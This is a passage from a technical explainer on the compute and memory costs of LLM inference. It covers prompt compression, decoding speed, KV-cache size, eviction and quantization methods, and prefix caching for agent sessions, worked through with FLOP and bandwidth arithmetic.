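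A search system can therefore encode each passage when it first retrieves it and keep the vectors, rather than encode its whole collection in advance. REFRAG's test collection has 400 million passages of fewer than 200 words each, and at the measured speed, encoding all of them would take one A100 up to six days. That is feasible, but encoding in advance speeds up only the first use of each passage. The vectors can go anywhere in a later prompt, which is harder with an ordinary KV cache. But they work only with the large model that was trained to use them, so replacing that model usually means encoding everything again.

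### The training each method needs

Unlike most methods that delete words, these usually require changes to the large model itself.

| Method | What needs training | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| REFRAG | Encoder, projection, policy and the whole large model | 20 billion tokens of books and scientific papers, used four times, then 1.1 million examples of questions and other tasks |
| COMI | Encoder, one connecting layer and the large model's attention matrices | 100,000 examples from five datasets |
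| DeepSeek-OCR | Vision encoder and language model | 30 million PDF pages, plus charts, formulas, photographs and ordinary text |
| Glyph | Vision-language model | About 680,000 examples in the first stage, then two shorter stages |
| Images with a general-purpose model | Nothing further | None |

REFRAG's training has to proceed in stages. The encoder first learns to produce vectors from which the unchanged large model can reconstruct a single chunk, then two chunks, and so on up to 256. The large model itself starts to learn only after that. When Lin and colleagues skipped the gradual increase, the model failed to learn even the reconstruction.

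It takes many requests to recover the compute used for this training. If the large model processes only half of the 80 billion training tokens, because the rest reach it as chunk vectors, training it takes about 1.6 million quadrillion FLOPs. Compressing a prompt of 16,384 tokens by a factor of 16 saves about 0.27 quadrillion FLOPs, so it takes about six million such prompts to offset the training. A large search service might handle that many in a day, but a company with a few thousand requests a day would need years.

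Customers of commercial models usually can't use REFRAG or COMI, because these services accept text and images but not vectors. Rendering text as images is the only one of these methods they can try on their own, and the model may not have been specially trained for it.

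## Generating the output: the cost that remains

After prefill, the model still has to write its answer one token at a time. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a token that follows a 128,000-token prompt takes about 474 billion FLOPs, which two H100s could perform in 0.12 milliseconds. But the step takes at least 13.5 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long as the arithmetic alone, because the chips also have to read the weights and the KV cache from memory.

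### How long a decoding step takes

A server usually works on several requests at once, called a batch. In each decoding step, it reads the weights once for the whole batch, reads each request's own cache, and produces one token per request. *Inference Arithmetic*, an online article, gives the time as

step time ≈ (weights + B × cache per request) / bandwidth

where B is the number of requests in the batch, the weights and caches are in bytes, and the bandwidth is in bytes per second.

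At 8-bit precision, the 70-billion-parameter model has 69.3 gigabytes of weights and stores about 164 kilobytes of keys and values per token. Two H100s can read 6.7 trillion bytes per second. *How fast can an LLM go?* works through an example with 64 users, whose requests average 1,536 tokens halfway through the answer. Their caches add 16.1 gigabytes to the data read at each step, so a step takes 12.75 milliseconds, compared with 10.4 milliseconds for one user. The server therefore produces 64 times as many tokens per step, and each step takes only 23 percent longer. Schreiber describes the weights as a fixed cost shared by the batch and the cache as an added variable cost.

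Compressing the prompt reduces only the part of each step's time that depends on prompt length. The table shows the time per step in milliseconds after prompts of 128,000 tokens and after the same prompts compressed to 32,000 tokens.

| Users | Full prompts | Compressed prompts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 22.9 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

One user's cache takes up 21 gigabytes, less than a third as much as the weights, so removing three quarters of it makes little difference. With four users, the caches are larger than the weights, but the speedup approaches the compression ratio of 4 only when they are far larger. In this model, the caches and weights are the same size when the requests in the batch contain about 423,000 tokens in total. For the 64 users with short requests, compressing their 1,024-token prompts fourfold would make each step only about 10 percent faster.

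In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights term also depends on batch size, because different requests use different experts. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6 reads more experts with each added user until the batch reaches about 100 users. Beyond that, each step reads nearly all one trillion parameters, although each token uses only 32 billion.

### A whole request in seconds

The next table adds prefill, again for one user with a 128,000-token prompt and r = 4. Prefill takes at least 9.9 seconds for the full prompt and 1.5 seconds for the compressed one. The last column gives the factor by which compression reduces the FLOPs of the whole request.

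| Output tokens | Full prompt | Compressed prompt | Speedup | Reduction in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.6 s | 3.7 s | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 2,000 | 36.9 s | 23.7 s | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 20,000 | 284 s | 229 s | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Compression removes most of the waiting time for a short answer. With 20,000 output tokens, which a reasoning model can easily write, it removes less than a fifth, because decoding takes 96 percent of the time and each decoding step becomes only 1.2 times faster. The FLOPs still fall by a factor of 4.6.

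Compression saves more time when several users share the chips. If four such requests arrive together and the server finishes all the prefills before starting the answers, 2,000-token answers take about 86 seconds with the full prompts and 33 seconds with the compressed ones, a speedup of 2.6. The server has to process each prompt separately, so prefill takes four times as long as for one user, but each read of the weights serves all four answers.

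### Decoding speed in REFRAG

Lin and colleagues measured both prefill and decoding for REFRAG, their method for replacing each chunk of text with a single vector. With 16 tokens per vector and a context of 16,384 tokens, the first token arrived 16.5 times sooner, but each later token came only about 3 times faster at long contexts. Throughput, in tokens per second, rose by a factor of up to 6.78 with stored vectors and 6.06 when the system had to compute them first.

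Even the threefold speedup is higher than the step formula predicts. The test used LLaMA-2-7B, which has about 13.5 gigabytes of weights at 16-bit precision and an 8.6-gigabyte cache for 16,384 tokens. Shrinking the cache to a sixteenth of its size should make a step about 1.6 times faster. The software may have handled the cache inefficiently, for example by copying it at every step, so that shrinking it saved more time than the formula predicts.

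This model also benefits more than most newer ones would, because its attention heads do not share keys and values. In Lin and colleagues' setup, it stores about 524 kilobytes per token, more than three times what the 70-billion-parameter model stores at 8-bit precision.

The throughput figure probably comes from short answers. An overall speedup of 6.78 from a 16.5-fold gain in prefill and a threefold gain in decoding implies that prefill took about two thirds of the original time. With longer answers, the overall speedup would fall towards 3. The test handled one request at a time, so it does not measure how many more users a busy server could handle.

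### Running prefill during decoding

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and leaves memory bandwidth unused, while decoding does the opposite, so many servers combine the two. In chunked prefill, a server splits a new prompt into pieces and processes one piece in each decoding step, along with the next token of every answer in progress. The chips have to read the weights for those answers anyway, so processing the prompt tokens with the same weights takes little extra time.

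*How fast can an LLM go?* calculates how much prefill fits into the compute left unused during generation. On H100s, multiplying by the weight matrices becomes compute-bound at about 295 tokens per step. With 64 users, each step processes 64 output tokens, which leaves room for 231 prompt tokens. While generating a 1,024-token answer for each user, the server can therefore process about 236,000 prompt tokens with almost no added time. The next 64 prompts, at 1,024 tokens each, need only 66,000.

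By the same calculation, the server could process prompts of up to about 3,700 tokens in the gaps. Compressing these prompts would save FLOPs but would not let the server produce many more tokens, because those FLOPs would have run on otherwise idle arithmetic units. The user would still get the first token sooner, because at 231 tokens per step a 3,000-token prompt needs 13 steps and a 750-token prompt needs four.

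When prompts are long and answers are short, the prefill doesn't fit into the compute left idle during generation. For each output token, a server with B users has room for about 295/B − 1 prompt tokens, or 3.6 with 64 users and 294 with one. The median request on the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied has 372 input tokens for each output token. If the server had to process all that input from scratch, the prefill would not fit at any batch size, and compressing the prompt would free chip time for other users.

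### Epoch AI's model of a Kimi K2.6 server

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, a recent NVIDIA design. The rack can read 576 trillion bytes per second and perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit FLOPs per second. Each user sends 8,000 input tokens and receives 1,000 output tokens. The table gives the time in milliseconds for a batch of B users, assuming ideal hardware.

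| Phase | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens per user | 1.0B | 0.9 + 0.0005B |
| Decoding, 1,000 tokens per user | 0.5B | 868 + 0.5B |

Prefill is limited by compute and takes about 1 millisecond per user. Decoding is limited by memory bandwidth. Reading 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds, and reading the caches adds half a millisecond per user.

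Chunked prefill lets the arithmetic of both phases overlap with the data movement of both phases. A batch of B users then takes 1.5B or 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, whichever is longer. The two times are equal at 869 users, where overlapping cuts the total from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3.

If a tool compresses every prompt to 2,000 tokens, prefill arithmetic falls from about 1 to 0.2 milliseconds per user, and cache reading falls from 0.5 to about 0.15.

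| Users | Full prompts | Compressed prompts | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 929 ms | 1.15 times |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,400 ms or less | at least 2.1 times |

With 400 users, the batch is bandwidth-bound, so the whole gain comes from the smaller caches and none from the saved prefill FLOPs. With 2,000 users, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so saving FLOPs directly raises the number of tokens the rack can produce. The figure of 1,400 milliseconds is calculated with the decoding arithmetic unchanged, but that arithmetic would also fall somewhat because each output token has fewer tokens to attend to.

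The threshold of 869 users is approximate. Epoch AI gives the decoding arithmetic as 0.3B in one place but uses 0.5B in the combined formula. With 0.3B, the threshold would be about 1,100. Real hardware also falls short of its specifications. Epoch AI compared the model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor with apparently the same architecture, and estimated that servers reach 65 percent of the maximum arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of the memory bandwidth. Because memory falls further short than arithmetic, the batch would stay bandwidth-bound up to roughly 4,500 users.

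Speculative decoding, which uses drafts from a small model, has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that it makes decoding three times faster as long as memory is the bottleneck. With both this speedup and the measured efficiencies included, the threshold comes back to about 550 users, or fewer if we also count the extra arithmetic for rejected drafts.

Longer prompts lower the threshold more predictably. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI estimates it at 130 users instead of 869, because arithmetic grows faster than data movement. A rack with 500 users would be compute-bound with 25,000-token prompts and bandwidth-bound with 8,000-token prompts. Compressing prompts from 25,000 to 8,000 tokens would save chip time, but further cuts would save much less.

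Chunked prefill also works less well for long prompts. The server can send prompt tokens and output tokens through the weight matrices together, but it has to compute attention separately for each request because each has its own cache. Part of the attention work therefore adds to the total time even when the batch is bandwidth-bound, so reducing attention FLOPs can save time below the threshold too. Epoch AI found that this effect is small at 8,000 tokens and larger at greater lengths.

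### Forty times the capacity

Epoch AI then estimated how many output tokens per second all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6. The estimates account for the measured efficiencies, speculative decoding and the separate attention step, and assume 1,000 output tokens per request.

| Input tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
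| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Capacity is 40 times higher at 8,000 input tokens than at 128,000, although the prompts are only 16 times shorter. The prefill formula gives about 43 times fewer FLOPs for the shorter prompt, so the estimated capacity gain is roughly what one would expect if arithmetic were the main bottleneck.

Judging by the table, more moderate compression would also raise capacity. Cutting prompts from 128,000 to 25,000 tokens, a ratio of about 5, would raise it by a factor of 12, and cutting them from 25,000 to 8,000, a ratio of about 3, would raise it by a factor of 3.3. Prefill savings can therefore be worthless on a lightly loaded server with short prompts and very valuable on a busy one with long prompts.

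These are upper estimates of the benefit because they leave out the compute the compressor uses, and because Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn with nothing already cached.

### Do compressed prompts lead to longer answers?

These calculations assume that the answer stays the same length. But a model may write more if compression has removed something it needs. Ge found this when models read text as images, and their outputs grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Writing the extra tokens can take much longer than the shorter prompt saves. In the 70-billion-parameter model, removing 15 tokens from a short prompt saves about half a millisecond of prefill, while writing 18 more tokens takes about 190 milliseconds.

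In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) sent programming, mathematics and science questions to commercial models, keeping all, 70, 50 or 30 percent of each prompt. When he kept 30 percent, DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from about 20 to 798 tokens. GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed between 20 and 39 tokens at every level.

Johnson also estimates that DeepSeek-Chat's energy use rose by up to 2,140 percent. He could not measure the power used in the companies' data centres, so he used a formula that counts each output token as about four input tokens. The figure therefore largely reflects the growth in output. When he tested the formula on two smaller models he could run locally, its average error was about 35 percent.

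The quality results are a more serious problem. Across all compression levels, the models passed only about 7 percent of the tests, so the experiment mostly compares failed outputs. With full prompts they passed 26 percent, which is low for these benchmarks and suggests a problem with the test setup. With 70 percent of the prompt, the rate fell to 1.5 percent.

*Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026) explains much of this collapse. The first study compressed each prompt by keeping its first words and deleting the rest. A good compressor would try to keep the description of the task, but in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, that description comes in the middle of the prompt. The cut could leave only "Write a Python function to solve", with no indication of what to solve.

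In a pilot for this second study, DeepSeek-Chat's answers instead shrank from 123 to 68 tokens on HumanEval, where models complete a function from its opening lines. But the pilot had only ten prompts and used different instructions and a higher output limit than the main run. In the main run, with 50 prompts per condition, answers were longer on all three benchmarks when 30 percent of the prompt remained.

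| Benchmark | Output tokens, full prompt | Output tokens, 30% kept | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 25 | 131 | 5.2 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60 | 684 | 11 times |
| MBPP | 18 | 1,020 | 56 times |

The MBPP answers would probably have been longer without the limit of 1,024 tokens. Johnson attributes the differences to how much of the instruction survives the cut. This is plausible, since HumanEval prompts begin with the function's name and inputs. But he assigned the survival scores by judgment, so their match with the results is weak evidence. Output growth also varied by model, averaging 18-fold for DeepSeek-Chat, 4.8-fold for Mistral-Large and 1.9-fold for GPT-4o-mini across the three benchmarks.

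The study also cites direct power measurements of a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on a gaming graphics card. Shorter prompts reduced the total number of tokens by 17.4 percent but energy use by only 4.8 percent.

Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, used a stronger design. They took 1,199 instructions that software agents had written for other agents, randomly assigned each to one of six levels or styles of compression, and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answers averaged 916 tokens with the full instructions, 664 with half of the text and 946 with a fifth of it. The difference between 916 and 946 is well within chance, with a 95 percent interval from a 30 percent decrease to a 44 percent increase.

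Keeping half of the text lowered the average cost by 28 percent, but at the prices in the study, only about 4 percent of that saving came from the shorter input. The rest came from shorter answers, which may also have been less complete. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, these answers scored 0.72 against answers to the full instructions, below the 0.85 threshold Johnson and Lee had set in advance.

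The trial also lost most of its data, mainly because the account ran out of credit. Only 358 calls succeeded, and six of those used instructions from the longest third. The instructions in the successful calls averaged 76 tokens before compression. Because these inputs were short and the trial, like the earlier studies, cut text off instead of using a trained compressor, it provides little evidence about long documents.

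Smaller increases also occur with gentler compression. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words from benchmark questions and compared answers from eight models. The table shows the average change for the four commercial models.

| Model | Change in total cost | Output tokens added | Input tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | 18.0 | 15.3 |
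| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | 0.1 | 15.3 |

The model labelled GPT-5.4 may be an older one, because the paper's price list identifies it as a GPT-5 version from August 2025. The increases may also be slightly too low, since answers were limited to 400 tokens for full questions and 300 for shortened ones. Still, an extra 10 or 20 output tokens would hardly matter if compression removed tens of thousands of input tokens.

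Adeyemi and colleagues had more success when they shortened the output directly. They left the question intact and told the model to answer in the same clipped style, and the average cost fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three of the four commercial models. The exception was again the model labelled GPT-5.4, because most of its billed output was hidden reasoning that the instruction did not shorten. The savings were largest for questions that need only a letter or a yes or no as an answer.

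The best evidence on long inputs comes from *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested three kinds of compression on more than 4,700 questions about long texts and meeting transcripts: ordinary summaries, LLMLingua-2, and a dense shorthand of abbreviations, symbols and several languages that one model writes for another. With all three, models generally reasoned for longer as compression became stronger, though with mild compression they sometimes reasoned for less time than with the full text. The researchers suggest that models need extra steps to reconstruct an answer when the evidence is incomplete or harder to use.

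The longer the original answer, the smaller the percentage growth that would cancel the time saved. For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token prompt and r = 4, a 200-token answer could grow to about 1,000 tokens before the compressed request took as long as the original. A 2,000-token answer could grow by about 59 percent, and a 20,000-token answer by 24 percent.

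## Memory: what a shorter input frees

The KV cache stays in memory throughout decoding. For one request, its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 bytes, or the 164 kilobytes used earlier. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies the formula to this architecture and gets 21 gigabytes for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. The weights take another 69.3 gigabytes.

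The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so compressing the prompt by a factor of r shrinks the cache by at most the same factor. For the 100,000-token report with r = 4, prefill FLOPs fall by a factor of 6.3, while the cache falls by a factor of 4, from 16.4 to 4.1 gigabytes. A long answer reduces this factor because its tokens are also stored in the cache. After 20,000 output tokens, the cache with the compressed report is smaller than with the full one by a factor of only 2.7.

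For a single user with a 128,000-token prompt, fourfold compression frees about 16 of 90 gigabytes, or 17 percent. The rest is mostly weights.

### Why memory no longer grows with the square

Attention's FLOPs grow with the square of the prompt's length. Its memory did too in older programs, but FlashAttention avoids this by never storing the full table of scores.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer. At 32,000 tokens and 16-bit precision, the score tables for one layer would take 66 gigabytes, while the KV cache for all 32 layers takes 4.2 gigabytes.

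Some research methods still build the full table of attention scores. One of them, H2O, is meant to save memory by adding up the attention each token receives and deleting the cache entries of tokens that receive little. In *FastKV*, Jo, Song and colleagues (2025) ran H2O with Llama 3.1 8B on an A100. It was slower than the unmodified model at 8K tokens and ran out of memory with longer prompts.

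### Room for more requests

All requests share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. The table shows the total memory for the 70-billion-parameter model when every prompt has 128,000 tokens and when a tool has cut each prompt to 32,000.

| Requests at once | Full prompts | Compressed prompts | Memory freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 GB | 75 GB | 17% |
| 4 | 153 GB | 90 GB | 41% |
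| 16 | 405 GB | 153 GB | 62% |

With 16 full prompts, the caches take almost five times as much memory as the weights. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) notes that caches often grow larger than the model's parameters.

Singh calculates how many tokens fit on a chip by subtracting the weights from its memory and dividing the rest by the cache size per token. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes, enough for the weights and about 553,000 tokens, ignoring the working space that real servers also need. They can therefore hold four full prompts or 17 compressed ones. Each decoding step reads about the same amount of data in both cases, so the server can write roughly four times as many tokens per second with the compressed prompts, provided prefill keeps up.

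Compression can also determine whether a request fits in memory. A single H100 has room for only about 65,000 tokens alongside the model's weights, so the 100,000-token report doesn't fit, but a 25,000-token version does.

The server could instead keep part of the cache in its ordinary memory, outside the graphics chip. Singh puts the usual connection between the two at 64 gigabytes per second, about 50 times slower than the H100's own memory. Reading a 21-gigabyte cache over that connection would take a third of a second for every output token.

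Whether other requests can use the freed space depends on the server's software. Older programs reserved enough memory for each request to reach the maximum allowed length, so a shorter prompt freed nothing for the others. Singh cites measurements in which such programs wasted 60 to 80 percent of cache memory. Current programs usually assign memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as the cache grows, which reduces the waste to less than 4 percent.

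### Discarding entries and storing fewer bits

A provider can also shrink the cache without shortening the prompt. Eviction, for example, discards the keys and values of some tokens after the model has computed them. SnapKV, a widely used eviction method, adds up the attention each earlier token receives from the last few tokens of the prompt. It keeps the entries for the tokens with the highest totals and for the most recent tokens.

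Another way is quantization, which keeps every entry but stores its numbers in fewer bits. KIVI divides the numbers into groups and rounds each one to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest in its group. With 2 bits, there are only four levels, so one extreme number spreads them far apart and makes the rest of the group imprecise. KIVI groups keys by position because their extreme numbers tend to occur at the same few positions in every token's vector, and it groups values by token because their extreme numbers are concentrated in certain tokens.

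*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compared these methods using Llama 3.1 8B on an A100. The times below are averages for prompts of about 9,000 to 65,000 tokens, and the scores come from other, mostly shorter texts.

| Method | Time to first token | Cache reduction | Questions (HotpotQA) | Summaries (Multi-News) |
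|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 3.87 s | – | 55.7 | 27.2 |
| SnapKV, 75% discarded | 3.98 s | 4.0 times | 59.2 | 23.0 |
| KIVI, 4 bits | 4.04 s | 3.2 times | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 4.05 s | 5.3 times | 54.4 | 27.0 |

None of these methods shortened the wait for the first token, because the model still had to process the whole prompt. Selecting or rounding the entries added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Cutting the prompt to a quarter of its length would have reduced both the cache and the prefill FLOPs at least fourfold, not counting the compressor.

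KIVI shrinks the cache by a factor of 3.2 when it goes from 16 to 4 bits, rather than by 4, because it also stores a scale and an offset for every group of 32 numbers. If these take 16 bits each, they add one bit per number, so each number takes 5 bits and the factor is 16/5. The same calculation for 2 bits gives 16/3, or about 5.3. A server that already stores its cache in 8 bits, as in the 70-billion-parameter example, would shrink it by a factor of only 1.6 by switching to 4.

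Storing the cache in fewer bits doesn't necessarily make decoding faster either. In Agrawal and Mayer's tests, decoding was somewhat slower with KIVI than with the full cache, while with SnapKV it was at least as fast. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving*, note that converting the numbers back takes time. They expect a speedup mainly when moving data is the bottleneck and the software integrates the conversion well.

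SnapKV's summaries were noticeably worse, probably because a summary draws on the whole text. Eviction is also permanent, and Singh warns that accuracy can drop abruptly on tasks that may need any part of the prompt. Still, eviction loses less information than deleting the same words from the prompt, because the model has already processed them. If a later sentence refers to a discarded one, the later sentence's keys and values may still contain some of the discarded information.

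If a server discards cache entries only at the end of prefill, it briefly needs memory for the entire cache. A shorter prompt avoids this peak.

Combining the methods multiplies the savings in bytes. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) measured peak memory for Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit and 4-bit caches, with and without discarding half of the entries. Using both methods saved more than either alone, especially with long prompts. For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model, fourfold prompt compression shrinks the cache from 21 to 5.2 gigabytes, and KIVI's 4-bit format would shrink it further, to about 3.3. The weights would then take up 95 percent of the memory, so more compression would free very little.

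### Reducing prefill and the cache separately

When a tool shortens the prompt, one ratio determines both how much prefill work remains and how large the cache is, so the two can't be set separately. Some methods that drop tokens during prefill have the same limitation. PyramidInfer drops more tokens at each layer and caches the rest, so doing 60 percent of the prefill work means keeping 60 percent of the cache.

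FastKV lets the provider choose the two amounts separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, it works as follows:

1. All prompt tokens pass through the first 16 of the 32 layers.
2. The program ranks the tokens by how much attention the last few tokens pay to them, and sends only the top 20 percent through the remaining layers.
3. Each layer separately selects which keys and values to keep for decoding, for example a tenth of the prompt's.

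The second step reduces prefill to (16 + 16 × 0.2)/32, or 60 percent of the original work per token. The third step can then keep 20 or 10 percent of the cache without changing that figure. Jo and colleagues wait until the middle of the model to drop tokens because the tokens that matter differ among the early layers but are mostly the same across later layers.

The table gives average LongBench scores. GemFilter, another method in the comparison, runs the whole prompt through 13 layers to choose tokens, then starts again with only those tokens.

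| Method | Prefill work | Cache kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and cache | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| SnapKV | 100% | 10% | 49 |
| PyramidInfer | 60% | 60% | 39 |
| GemFilter | 51% | 10% | 39 |
| FastKV | 60% | 20% | 49 |
| FastKV | 60% | 10% | 48 |

PyramidInfer's score is probably too low, because its software ran out of memory on long inputs and Jo and colleagues had to cut them to 8K tokens. The comparison with GemFilter doesn't have this problem.

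FastKV made prefill up to 1.82 times faster, almost the same gain as the FLOP formula predicts at 128K tokens. The upper half of the model processes only a fifth of the tokens, which form a twenty-fifth of the token pairs. Across the whole model, this cuts weight-matrix FLOPs to 60 percent of the original and attention FLOPs to 52 percent. Attention makes up 71 percent of the original FLOPs at this length, so the total should fall by a factor of 1.84.

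LongBench understates the accuracy lost with a small cache. On RULER, which has harder search tasks, FastKV averaged 75.6 percent with a tenth of the cache, compared with 86.0 percent for the full cache. SnapKV, which ran the full prefill, scored only 73.6 percent with a cache the same size as FastKV's, so most of the loss seems to come from discarding entries rather than from shortening the prefill.

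### The compressor's own memory

A tool that shortens prompts needs memory for its own model. Kummer and colleagues measured this on an A100.

| Compressor | Short prompts | Longest prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua | 12.5 GB | 16.5 GB (8,000 tokens) |
| LLMLingua-2 | about 2 GB | 3.25 GB (48,000 tokens) |
| LLMLingua-2-small | 0.66 GB | 1.5 GB (48,000 tokens) |

At r = 4, compression frees about 123 kilobytes per original prompt token in the 70-billion-parameter model. LLMLingua-2 therefore frees more memory than it uses once the prompts on the server total about 26,000 tokens. The original LLMLingua reaches that point at about 134,000 tokens, more than the 100,000-token report contains. One copy of the compressor can serve many users, so its memory use matters less on a busy server. A provider can also run the compressor on a separate, cheaper chip.

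Kummer and colleagues also claim that compression lowers GPU memory use by 75 percent for prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, although they measured memory only for the compressors. The figure would be plausible for the cache alone at r = 4, but it can't be right for all the memory used by Mistral 7B, one of their models. At 16-bit precision, the model's weights take about 14.5 gigabytes and the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 gigabyte, so fourfold compression would free only about 5 percent of the total.

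### Newer models leave less to free

Several recent designs store far less per token. The online article *kv cache calculations* works out cache sizes from the models' published configurations, assuming 16-bit numbers. The last column shows how much memory fourfold compression would free per million prompt tokens on a server.

| Model | Cache per token | Freed per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The 70-billion-parameter model | 328 kB | 246 GB |
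| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kB | 53 GB |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 25 kB | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8 kB | 7.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.2 kB | 2.4 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, and only 12 of Qwen3-Next's 48 layers have a cache that grows with the input. The newer DeepSeek models save memory by merging cache entries, and V4.1-Flash also shares them between layers.

Sliding windows also reduce the saving. Google's Gemma 4 31B stores about 870 kilobytes for each recent token, but 50 of its 60 layers discard a token's data once it leaves the window. Removing a token from a prompt much longer than the window therefore frees only about 51 kilobytes.

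Sparse attention by itself doesn't shrink the cache. A model may use only 2,048 earlier tokens at each step, but it has to keep every earlier token in the cache because the next step may select different ones. The indexer also needs its own keys. At 16-bit precision, these would raise DeepSeek-V3.2's cache from 70 to 86 kilobytes per token, but the model stores the indexer keys in fewer bits.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens, the models' cache is about 2 percent the size of a common baseline, which is attention with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 16 bits. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, the baseline cache would take 250 gigabytes, so V4-Pro's would take about 5 gigabytes. This is about half of what the table implies for V4-Pro, because the model stores most of its cache in 8 bits. V4-Pro needs 10 percent as much cache as DeepSeek-V3.2, and V4-Flash needs 7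 percent.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives an even smaller figure of 890 bytes per token, using 4-bit numbers. The figure excludes a small cache for the most recent tokens, whose size doesn't depend on the prompt's length. At that rate, a million-token prompt takes about 0.9 gigabytes, and compressing it fourfold frees less than 0.7. LLMLingua-2 itself takes 3.25 gigabytes, so it would save memory only if the server were handling at least five such prompts at once.

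## Cached prompts, agents and prices

In prefix caching, a server keeps a prompt's KV cache after it sends the answer. If a later request begins with the same tokens, the server loads the stored keys and values and runs prefill only on the rest. Compression then saves much less, because most of a cached prompt needs no prefill.

Reusing the cache gives the same result as a full prefill, because a token's keys and values never depend on later text. But a change at token 300 affects the keys and values of every token after it, so the server can reuse the cache only from the first token up to the first difference. If a program puts the current time at the top of each prompt, the server can't reuse anything below it.

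### The work that remains

Suppose the server has cached n tokens and the user adds u new ones. Each new token takes 2N FLOPs in the weight matrices and 4Ldn to attend to the cached tokens, so the new work is about

2Nu + 4Ldun

The new tokens also attend to one another, which adds 2Ldu², but that term is negligible when u is much smaller than n. The work then grows only linearly with n.

For example, a user might ask a 1,000-token follow-up question about the 100,000-token report. With the report cached, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 0.40 quadrillion FLOPs to process the question. Without the cache, it needs 27.4 quadrillion, or 68 times as many. Caching cuts the minimum time on two H100s from 6.9 seconds to 0.1.

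If the server had instead cached a version of the report with 25,000 tokens, the question would take 0.21 quadrillion FLOPs. Compression would save 0.20 quadrillion, less than a hundredth of the 22.7 quadrillion it saves in a full prefill. The reduction factor also falls, from 6.3 to 2.0. For a cached prompt it is

(n* + 2n)/(n* + 2n/r)

which is always below r.

Before the server can reuse the shorter version, it has to run prefill on it. This takes 4.3 quadrillion FLOPs, about ten times as many as processing the question with the original report cached. The shorter version then saves about 0.2 trillion FLOPs for each new token the model reads or writes. These savings take about 22,000 new tokens to offset the prefill, even without counting the compressor's computation.

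### An agent with fifty calls

Suppose an agent's first prompt has 20,000 tokens, and each of the next 49 calls to the model adds 2,000 tokens for the model's last output and the result of the program the agent ran. The last prompt then has 118,000 tokens, close to the median in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected.

Without caching, the server processes 20,000 + 22,000 + … + 118,000 = 3.45 million input tokens. With perfect caching, it processes each token once, for a total of 118,000. The table also includes fourfold compression and gives FLOPs for the 70-billion-parameter model, excluding those used by the compressor.

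| Method | Input tokens processed | Quadrillion FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 3,450,000 | 845 |
| Whole prompt compressed anew for each call, no reuse | 862,500 | 142 |
| Caching, no compression | 118,000 | 34.6 |
| Caching, first 20,000 tokens compressed once | 103,000 | 28.2 |
| Caching, every new piece compressed once | 29,500 | 5.2 |

A tool that selects text for the current question changes the prompt on every call and so breaks the cache. In this example, it makes the server do four times as much work as caching alone. To match caching, the tool would need a compression ratio of about 15 instead of 4. The compressor also has to process all 3.45 million tokens, which would take LLMLingua-2 about three and a half minutes at the speed Kummer and colleagues measured.

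Compressing each piece once, when it arrives, keeps the cache intact. It reduces the FLOPs by a factor of 6.6, the same as for a single uncached prompt of 118,000 tokens. The compressor processes only 118,000 tokens, which takes about seven seconds. But it selects what to keep before anyone knows what later calls will need, so a compression ratio of 4 may be too high.

Caching avoids reprocessing earlier tokens, but attention compute still grows with the square of the prompt's length. With perfect caching, the whole session takes as many FLOPs as one prefill of the final prompt. A cache miss on the last call would require that full prefill, and so as many FLOPs as all fifty perfectly cached calls together.

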